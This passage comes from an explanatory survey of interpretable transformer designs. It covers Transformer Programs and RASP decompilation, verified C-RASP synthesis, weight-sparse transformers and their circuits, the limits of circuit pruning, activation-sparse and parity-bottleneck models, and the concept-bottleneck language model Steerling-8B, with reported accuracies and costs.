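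The search for good choices can also fail from the start. Friedman and colleagues tested this on string reversal, for which they wrote a correct program by hand using two layers with one head each. Models of that size trained from random starting points got about 24% of tokens right on strings of up to 16 tokens. When the researchers set the attention rules and the choices of variables by hand and trained the rest, three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When training had to find which variables the second attention layer reads, accuracy fell to between 13.7% and 20.2%. Gradient descent therefore usually fails to find a solution that the architecture can express.

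### Accuracy on short sequences and on text

The main tests were seven tasks from the original RASP paper. Inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks. The table also gives later results from Lee and colleagues, who trained their own models and scored them by exact match.

| Task | Tokens correct (%), Friedman and colleagues | Whole answers correct (%), Lee and colleagues | Lines of code, Friedman and colleagues |
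|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the string | 99.79 | 99.79 | 713 |
| Histogram (how often each token occurs) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 160 |
| Double histogram (how many distinct tokens occur equally often) | 98.40 | 97.45 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.0 | 635 |
| Most-Freq (distinct tokens in order of frequency) | 75.69 | 16.45 | 666 |
| Dyck-1 (check one type of bracket) | 99.30 | 98.60 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 (check two types) | 99.09 | 95.75 | 733 |

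Accuracy per token was over 99% on five of the seven tasks, but this measure can be misleading. On Most-Freq, Lee's model got 82.89% of the tokens right but only about one in six entire answers.

Standard transformers did better on most tasks, but not on the two histogram tasks, where the built-in counting probably helped the restricted model. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and vocabulary size from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, and the standard transformer's lead grew to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

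The restricted model did better than the standard transformer on named entity recognition, which here meant finding the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences. Its F1 score was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for the standard transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds. Both networks were small, started from the same pretrained word vectors and learned from about 14,000 sentences, so the restrictions may have helped by limiting overfitting. This result is therefore not a good reason to expect the same advantage in larger models with more data.

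On four text classification tasks, Transformer Programs and standard transformers scored within 3 points of each other. But three of these tasks hardly require a transformer. On movie reviews, for example, a simple statistical method that ignores word order scored 77.8%, compared with 77.9% for the Transformer Program and 77.2% for the standard transformer.

All of these tasks require one label per input position or one per text. Unlike translation, none requires an output of a different length from the input, so they cover only the simplest kind of sequence-to-sequence problem.

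### Three hundred lines to sort eight tokens

Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program from a model with two layers of four heads each, smaller than the one in the table. The program was more than 99% accurate and about 300 lines long, not counting the classifier's weights. Tracr's sorting program has four lines, but that version can't handle repeated numbers.

The learned program sorts by adding up many clues about which token belongs at each position, whereas the human-written one counts smaller tokens. One of its heads checks for a 1 at output positions 1 and 2, and for a 4 at positions 3 to 6. If it finds a 1, it raises the score for outputting 1 early in the sequence. This is a reasonable clue because a 1 usually ends up near the front of a sorted list, but it would be misleading if the list contained several zeros. On short lists, the right token usually gets the highest total.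 Other parts of the program are more systematic. In one circuit, for instance, two heads together pass tokens from early positions to late ones and the reverse.

The code fully describes the model's computation, but much of it consists of brittle heuristics, and no line defines sorting. A reader can follow what each attention head does and still be unable to tell whether the program will sort a new list correctly. Friedman and colleagues say that for more complex tasks, a program is best understood as a collection of readable features rather than a single algorithm.

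Programs for text can also be hard to interpret because the values of their variables are groups of words. In the entity recognition model, each word has four variables with 32 possible values each. One value covers "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", and another covers words such as "at" and "In". A head copies this variable from the previous word, so "at" makes a place name more likely, which is easy to follow. But another value covers "second", "told", "b" and "did", and it's hard to say what a rule about that group means.

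Readable code is more useful for finding out why a particular answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues' histogram program scored 100% on its test set, but a verification tool found that it failed on seven copies of the number 4, outputting "six" every time. The code showed that a head correctly counted seven, but the classifier had no label for seven because no count of seven appeared in the training examples. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave correct answers on all 335,922 possible inputs.

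Lee and colleagues had less success understanding a frequency-ranking program. Given 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, it should have answered 4 3 1 but answered 4 4 1. At the second position, the other parts of the program favoured 3 over 4 by 15.894 to 15.797. Then a head correctly counted four 4s, and the classifier's weights for this count added −8.584 to the score for 3 and −1.445 to the score for 4, giving final scores of 7.310 and 14.353. This sum of learned weights explains the error exactly, but it doesn't reveal a mistake in reasoning that a person could correct. The program had more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components, and Lee and colleagues did not work out its overall ranking method. A retrained version got the same input wrong in a different way.

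### Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) aims to make the programs shorter and more accurate through three changes. First, training moves from Gumbel-Softmax to a related method as the temperature falls, which allows unwanted options to have a weight of exactly zero. Second, attention heads blend the matching rule with a graded score for each pair of positions, and a small network sets the blend according to how uncertain the match is. Third, numerical heads also receive information about position.

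In the experiments, accuracy on the double histogram task rose from 66.78% to 91.81%. On Most-Freq it rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, while the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. The program for a question classification task shrank the most, from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. On entity recognition, the two designs were about equal.

Two results give reason to doubt some of this improvement. The 66.78% baseline is far below the 98.40% that Friedman and colleagues had reported for the same design, and even the new model's 91.81% is lower than that. When Lee and colleagues implemented the changes for frequency ranking, average accuracy per token fell from 81.78% to 64.98%, though their version may have differed in its details.

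The blended attention could also make the code a less faithful description of the model. The code samples that Lai-Dang and colleagues publish contain matching rules but not the graded scores or the network that sets the blend. Both affect what a head copies, so it's unclear whether the printed rules alone determine the output.

### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a model for numerical tasks. Every variable in its residual stream is a single number. Attention can only copy a number from one position to another, and small MLPs with two inputs do the arithmetic.

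The method analyses the behaviour of each component rather than translating the trained weights directly. It checks whether each attention head's behaviour fits one of two patterns: copying from a fixed distance back, or copying the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, a symbolic regression program searches for a formula that reproduces its outputs.

One task is to output 1 if the current bit $c$ differs from the previous bit $p$, and 0 otherwise. The extracted code first computes

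$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(c - 0.41) - 0.61$$

and then outputs $-0.56v + 0.17c + 0.17p$. Few people would recognize the task from this. But multiplying it out and rounding gives $c + p - 2cp$, which is 1 exactly when the bits differ. An algebra program does this simplification automatically.

The extracted programs got every test answer right on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. The failures included division by three (67%) and a physics task about magnetism (2%). The errors were small on five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object.

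Zhang and colleagues could also change which solution the model learned by changing its architecture. To find the larger of two numbers, the model normally computes the answer with an MLP. When they removed the MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number with attention instead.

These programs are much shorter than Friedman's, but the method fits them to the model's behaviour, so they can differ from what the model computes. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that have no compact formula, such as recognizing palindromes. Since each module handles so few numbers at a time, a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

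### Programs that a machine can check

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) searched directly for programs in C-RASP, a version of RASP based on counting, without using a transformer. Theoretical work suggests that C-RASP can express the tasks on which transformers generalize to longer inputs.

A C-RASP program needs four rules to check whether brackets of one type are balanced. Two rules count the opening and closing brackets so far. Another flags any position where the closing count is higher than the opening count. The last accepts the string if there are no flags and the final counts are equal.

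The search starts with a program and changes one rule at a time. It keeps every change that improves the score and, to escape dead ends, some that don't. The score depends mainly on how many examples the program gets wrong, and then on its size. The method resembles the program search of Nye and colleagues, but has no neural network to suggest programs. It found programs with perfect accuracy on both training and test examples for 13 of 18 formal languages, in at most about 90 seconds each. For tasks that C-RASP can't express, such as deciding whether the number of a's is even, training accuracy stayed below 80%.

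Jiang and colleagues also translated C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, because good verification tools exist for it. These tools can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, of any length, or find a string on which they differ. With them, the search found a verified equivalent of a given program for 15 of the 18 languages within five minutes. The proof requires a correct program for comparison. The C-RASP programs also only accept or reject strings and do not yet translate them.

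The length of the programs that come out of trained models makes them much harder to verify automatically, as well as harder for people to read. Lee and colleagues needed about 100 minutes to check a double histogram program on inputs of length 7, including the start marker. At length 8, the verification tool had not finished after eight hours, so they ran the program on every possible input instead.

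### Short programs from ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small, unmodified transformers of the GPT-2 type in the standard way, each on a single task. They then tried to recover a program from the weights in two steps.

The first is an exact translation. The residual stream at any layer is a sum of contributions, each of which has taken a particular path from the input through certain heads. The translation gives each path its own variable. A first-layer head, for example, becomes four select operations, because it can compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. Multiplying the model's weight matrices together produces a table for each comparison, whose rows and columns stand for particular tokens or positions. A person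 can read these tables but not the original matrices.

The translation is exact only if layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream, can be replaced by a linear operation. Huang and colleagues found that this replacement usually works for models that generalize to longer inputs. Programs can also become very long, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A model with one layer of four heads became a program of 56 lines, while one with four such layers became 16,201,616 lines.

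The second step uses trainable gates to switch off connections that hardly affect the output, while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. The method then tries to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple named operations, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". Both models just mentioned had learned to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and both shrank to three lines. The program computes each symbol's share of the input and uses these shares as the output scores.

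To count as a success, a program has to match the original model on at least 90% of random test inputs. The two match on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position that was scored during training. The models trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, and the test inputs had up to 150.

| | Models that generalize to longer inputs | Programs recovered | Models that do not generalize | Programs recovered |
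|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Several of the programs use familiar methods. To copy a string without repeated tokens, the model first records the previous token at each position, then finds the position where that recorded token matches the current one. This is the two-head pattern from the letter-and-number task, but here an ordinary transformer learned it with no restrictions on its weights. The sorting program repeatedly finds the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote, which is a real sorting method, unlike the heuristics in Friedman's 300-line program.

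Wen and colleagues pointed out that transformers can solve the same bracket task with very different attention patterns, and the bracket programs help with this problem. For brackets nested up to 4 deep, the recovered program uses uniform attention to compare the number of opening and closing brackets. For depths of 2 and 12, the models gave different weights to the two kinds of bracket, but the programs were more complicated versions of the same algorithm, which the attention patterns alone would not have shown.

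The 90% criterion is fairly loose, because a program can pass while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten, and Huang and colleagues report the shortest program that passes. Random test inputs can also miss rare failures, as they did with the seven 4s. So a recovered program is close to a complete account of the model, whereas Friedman's conversion is exact. Line counts are not directly comparable, because one line of a recovered program can contain a table of learned numbers, and some MLPs have no simple replacement. For the sorting program, a person had to study sample inputs and outputs to see that one MLP picks out the largest entry.

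Even so, these results weaken the case for special architectures, at least on small algorithmic tasks. Models trained in the ordinary way often learned a general algorithm, which could be converted into a short program. Restricted training made every model convertible, but the models often learned a patchwork of rules, which converts into long code. A program's readability may therefore depend more on whether the model learned a general rule than on the model's design. The failures fit this explanation, since a model that relies on many special cases has no short program to find. Huang and colleagues could not decompile some of these models even when they required a match only on lengths seen in training.

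Friedman's method, which uses a special architecture, still has the advantage that it is guaranteed to produce exact code for any model it trains, even one that has learned something messy. Decompilation may produce nothing, as it did for five of the 14 formal languages on which the model generalized. Nobody has shown that it works for tasks such as entity recognition, where a short program may not exist. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because the training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for individual tasks, since researchers have already found induction heads in them.

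## Transformers with mostly zero weights

Transformer Programs are readable because each attention head can use only a few named variables. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried a looser restriction on larger models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they kept the standard architecture almost unchanged but forced most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron connects to only a few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream. The neurons and channels are still unnamed, so people have to work out what each one represents after training, but there are far fewer connections to follow.

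### Why fewer connections should help

In a dense transformer, which has hardly any zero weights, every MLP neuron reads from and writes to all the channels. The model can therefore spread a concept over hundreds of channels without needing extra connections. A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept stored that way, and using several neurons where one would do wastes connections. Gao and colleagues expected these limits to lead a model with mostly zero weights to store each concept in its own channel or neuron.

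Sparse weights also make the choice of axes matter. Suppose a neuron takes input from only the first of two channels, with weights (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would change the weights to about (0.71, 0.71), so the neuron would need two connections instead of one. Rotating a sparse model's residual stream would therefore break the limit on nonzero weights, whereas a dense model's can be rotated freely. The limit creates pressure during training toward some axes over others.

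Weight sparsity differs from activation sparsity, in which each feature is active only occasionally. A rarely active neuron can still connect to everything else, which makes its effects hard to trace. Weight sparsity guarantees that the interactions between features are sparse too, according to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

### Keeping only the largest weights

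The models are decoder-only transformers similar to GPT-2, trained to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it can keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7, it keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update moves it far enough from zero. Training starts with a dense model, and the number of weights kept is gradually reduced, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

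This method needs no relaxation because the remaining weights are ordinary numbers that gradient descent can adjust. People inspect the model as it is at the end of training, so the method avoids the drop in accuracy that Transformer Programs can have when mixtures turn into single choices.

The program also limits activations by keeping only the largest quarter of the values wherever a component reads or writes, and setting the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the balance between capability and readability.

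The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the resulting network as having a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in an ordinary network.

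### Finding the smallest circuit

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must continue with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each task requires only a single token, so the tasks don't test whether the model can produce a whole output string.

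For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that can perform it. A node in the circuit is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. One neuron that reads one channel and writes to another therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

Deleting a node means fixing its value at its average over the training data. The program learns which nodes to delete by minimizing

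$$\text{task loss} + \lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes it keeps and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs. A keep-or-delete choice has no useful gradient, so the program makes the hard choice when it runs the model but uses the slope of a smooth curve to learn from it. It then selects the circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right token.

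A circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average value. It is necessary if fixing only the circuit's nodes this way ruins performance. The circuits passed both tests.

Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Counting edges favours sparse models somewhat, because nodes that could be connected in a dense model almost always are. But a later replication that counted nodes also found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent difference on the third.

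### Closing a quotation mark

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training data, an opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to produce the matching `")` or `')`.

| Step | Part of the model | String opened with `("` | String opened with `('` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token embedding | Writes to a double-quote channel | Writes to a single-quote channel |
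| 2 | "Quote detector" neuron in the first MLP | Positive | Positive |
| 3 | "Quote type" neuron in the first MLP | Positive | Negative |
| 4 | Where the attention head looks | The opening quote | The opening quote |
| 5 | What the head copies to the last token | A positive number | A negative number |
| 6 | Output | `")` | `')` |

Step 4 works because the head uses the quote detector as its key. The query at the last token is always roughly the same positive number, so its product with the key is large only at the opening quote. The head uses the quote type as its value, and the sign of the copied number determines the output.

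Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by replacing it with a fixed number on all kinds of code. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, whereas removing the query raised it by 0.000147.

The diagram accounts for the task almost perfectly, but not for everything these parts do. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Only some nodes had the same meaning across all the training data. A researcher took about a day to work out a circuit, including some pruning by hand.

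### Counting brackets by averaging

In another task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which together mark it as a bracket.
2. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so it averages these marks. It writes the average to a channel that represents the depth of the list.
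3. A second head compares the depth with a threshold and signals "nested" only if the depth is high enough.

The second step can fail because an average depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is 0.05, and the model is likely to misclassify it as flat.

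The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and the error followed the falling value in the depth channel. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. The circuit also suggested a way to cause the opposite error. Unmatched opening brackets in a code comment led the model to close a flat list with two brackets.

This is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors they had not yet seen. The bracket programs that Huang and colleagues recovered from ordinary transformers also use even attention, but they compare the number of opening brackets with the number of closing ones. Dividing both counts by the length doesn't change which is larger, so those programs don't have this weakness.

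The circuit is less tidy than the one for quotes. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers also removed some components that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A third circuit tracks the type of a variable named `current`. One head copies the name to where the code creates the set or string. A later head matches that name and copies the type to where the model uses it. Gao and colleagues give only a rough outline of this algorithm.

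### Small circuits that mislead

Pruning can also produce a convincing circuit that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories and found several signs of this.

One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Pruning found circuits of about 10 nodes for this task. Drori then changed the correct answers to nonsense, "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. Pruning can apparently create a new mechanism by removing the right nodes, if the model has enough of them.

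Nodes could also change their meaning between a circuit and the full model. One node was negative on female names in its circuit but positive on male names in the full model. In another circuit, a head paid equal attention to all tokens, but in the full model it focused on the name.

The most worrying result is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should choose the pronoun that matches the first name. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

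These circuits came from setting deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average. Drori thinks the averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. The results show a flaw in the pruning method, not that sparse training fails to make models simpler. But they make the 16-fold figure weak evidence of faithfulness by itself. The quote and bracket circuits have better support, because Gao and colleagues also tested individual nodes by hand and, for brackets, predicted how the whole model would fail.

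### What sparsity costs

Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The wider model has more possible connections to choose from, but fewer actual connections per neuron.

Wider models need more computation, however. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same capability, both to train and to run. Skipping the zeros saves less than one might expect because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on full blocks and about 60 trillion on other work. Training also has to compute a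 gradient for every weight, including the zeros. Many neurons become inactive during training and stay that way.

Better software could narrow this gap but not close it, because even specialized hardware would need extra wiring to move individual weights around. Gao and colleagues therefore think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable AI systems. They also have not found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for mechanisms that larger models share.

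### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models might help explain dense models even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with "bridges". Before each attention and MLP block, one small network maps the dense model's vector to the sparse model's channels, and another maps it back.

The bridges are trained to translate accurately in both directions. They are also trained in hybrids, in which one model computes the first few layers, a bridge translates the result, and the other model computes the rest. The hybrid's predictions should match the dense model's, and they would not if a translation looked accurate but lost something important.

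A researcher can then change one readable channel in the sparse model and carry the change over. If the channel's value goes from $c$ to $c'$, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to that channel, the change to the dense model's vector is

$$\Delta h = s\,(c' - c)\,\mathbf{r},$$

where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the text contained a string that opened with a double quote, and the researchers changed the quote-type channel to its single-quote value. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second experiment, they took code ending in `return True` and changed a channel to the value it would have after `while True`. This made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

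So the dense model uses information that a single channel of the sparse model represents. But the experiments tested only two hand-picked features in small four-layer models, and they don't show that both models process the information in the same way. To save computation, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridges only for important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model instead of training a new one from scratch. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. This creates new units between $A$ and $B$, each of which reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Researchers can prune these units like neurons.

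Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and adjusting the remaining weights gave a loss of 3.44, using 20.6 million tokens of text. A model trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, using 2.9 billion tokens. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits found in the sparse-trained model hardly hurt performance, so those circuits weren't necessary. Only about 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models.

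### Can a person understand a single weight?

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) looks for descriptions of weights that hold across all the text a model normally handles.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. To test a function $f$, they switched the weight on only where $f$ was true. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss in this test, then

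$$\text{recovery}(f) = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A good description has a recovery near 1, and switching the weight on only where the description is false should recover almost nothing. The score is the smaller of $\text{recovery}(f)$ and $1 - \text{recovery}(\text{not } f)$, and a weight needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass. The function must also be false at least half the time, which rules out descriptions such as "always". For one weight in the OpenAI model, the function "the token is `import` or `from`" recovered the whole effect, and its negation recovered none.

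The strictest test required a good average score on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights | Nonzero weights with a reliable description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python model, Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15.0 |
| Story model, Drori | Sparse | 9.6 |
| Story model, Drori | Dense | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a small public language model | Dense | 0.4 |

On the text used to write the descriptions, Pythia's rate was 12.0%, so nearly all of its apparent successes were coincidences specific to that text. The rates also vary with the language model that writes the functions, by up to about 30 percentage points on a less strict test, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

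A neuron's weights can reveal more than its activity. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. Someone who saw only the neuron's activity might have called it a digit detector and missed these differences.

Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Some may be readable in a richer language. One weight in the quote circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token and 0.83 when it could look back eight tokens, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The method also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so even a good description of every weight would not fully explain a model.

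### Making the activations sparse instead

Sparse activations take less compute than sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. A language model described what activated each neuron and used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach that loss.

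The ParityTransformer applies activation sparsity to larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, placed a bottleneck before every MLP. It rewrites the incoming vector as a sum of a few features from a very long list,

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of active features, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\phi_i$ is its direction. The MLP receives only this sum, so any information it uses has to pass through the listed features.

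A list like this normally takes too much memory. In a model with 2,048 channels, the method can supply about 4.2 million directions, and storing them would take 8.6 billion numbers per layer. The ParityTransformer instead computes most directions from the feature's number, written in binary. Each channel has a fixed rule for which digits to check, and its sign is plus if those digits contain an even number of ones and minus if they contain an odd number. For feature 6, which is 110 in binary, a channel that checks the first two digits gets a plus sign, and one that checks the first and third gets a minus sign. The rules come from an error-correcting code, which guarantees that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The model also arranges features in levels and scores only those linked to features already chosen at the level above.

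Mack and colleagues measured the cost by training dense models to within 1% of the same loss. These figures are for versions with two levels of features:

| Size | Tokens, dense model | Tokens, ParityTransformer | Extra tokens | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 million parameters | 2.13 billion | 20 billion | 9.4 times | 1.47 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.0 billion | 20 billion | 6.7 times | 1.22 times |

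The estimated total training compute is 8 to 14 times that of a dense model. This is far below the estimate for sparse weights, but less of the model is interpretable. The bottleneck makes the input to each MLP interpretable, while the MLP's weights remain dense and attention operates on the ordinary residual stream. In early experiments, a bottleneck before attention gave less interpretable results.

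The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break a trained model's vectors into features. In three tests on known circuits, Mack and colleagues needed to edit fewer ParityTransformer features than autoencoder features to change the model's answer, which suggests that the model relies on its features more directly. But automatically written descriptions fitted ParityTransformer's features less well, scoring 0.796 compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of autoencoder. Unlike features in concept layers, these features have no meaning assigned in advance, so people still have to infer what each one stands for from the text that activates it.

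## Language models that predict through named concepts or prototypes

To build a concept bottleneck model, developers choose and name concepts, then train the model to base its predictions on them. This is meant to avoid the need to interpret features after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, built at the company Guide Labs.

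### From input to concepts to output

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks in 2020, for classification. Suppose a model has to identify birds. One network turns a photograph $x$ into scores $c$ for concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", and a second function computes the species $y$ from those scores alone:

$$x \to c \to y.$$

Training penalizes errors in both the concepts and the species, so it needs labels for both. If the second function is a weighted sum, we can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. The network that computes the concepts from the photograph is still opaque.

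A fixed list of named concepts is not enough for generating text. Concepts such as "cooking" and "formal tone" narrow down the next word, but they don't determine whether it is "the" or "a". In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues therefore gave generative models a second channel of unnamed concepts, which learns whatever the named ones miss. Steerling-8B has both channels and a third for anything left over.

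### Labels for 11 billion passages

To train such a model, Madsen and colleagues needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. They produced them automatically in three steps:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, mostly of about 150 to 256 tokens, and had a language model write tags for each one. A passage about finding rare Pokémon, for example, got tags such as "video-games", "streaks" and "how-to".
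2. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller network to assign the resulting concepts to new text, and ran it on about 11 billion passages.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Most are topics, and about 80 describe tone. The labels are noisy, and when a language model rated how well those from the third step fitted their passages, the average was 2.94 on a scale where 3 means "moderately present" and 5 means central to the text. Each label also marks only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, not at which word.

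### Splitting a token's score

Steerling-8B has 32 transformer layers, which produce a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers at each position. An ordinary model sends $h$ straight to the output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Steerling-8B, two small networks first take $h$ as input. One gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1, and the other does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts.

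Every concept also has a learned vector of its own. The model multiplies these vectors by their activations and adds them up, which gives a named part $\hat{k}$ and an unnamed part $\hat{u}$. The remainder is $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. If $W_y$ stands for the output layer's weights for token $y$, the token's score is

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

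Suppose the vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096, $h$ is (1.2, 1.0), and the output weights for "espresso" are (2, 1).

| Part | Activation | Concept's vector | Activation × vector | Added to the score for "espresso" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| "Italian food" | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.4 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
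| Remainder | – | – | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| Total | | | (1.2, 1.0) | 3.4 |

Each score splits exactly into concept contributions and a remainder because the output layer only multiplies and adds. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, so each score has at most 160 concept contributions.

But an exact split doesn't by itself show that the concepts matter, because the remainder is defined as whatever makes the columns add up. If the vector for "coffee" were a meaningless (0, −1), it would contribute −0.8, the remainder would contribute 3.5, and the total would still be 3.4. Madsen and colleagues point out in an appendix that the three parts always add up to $h$, so the transformer's final vector reaches the output layer unchanged. The concept layer in the finished model is therefore not a bottleneck in Koh's sense. Whether the model's predictions depend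 on the concepts is determined by how it was trained.

### How training keeps the channels apart

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of always predicting the next token, it learns to fill in tokens that the training program has masked, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, in any order within a block. The concept layer also works with ordinary next-token prediction. Pretraining minimizes a sum of four errors with equal weights:

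$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}.$$

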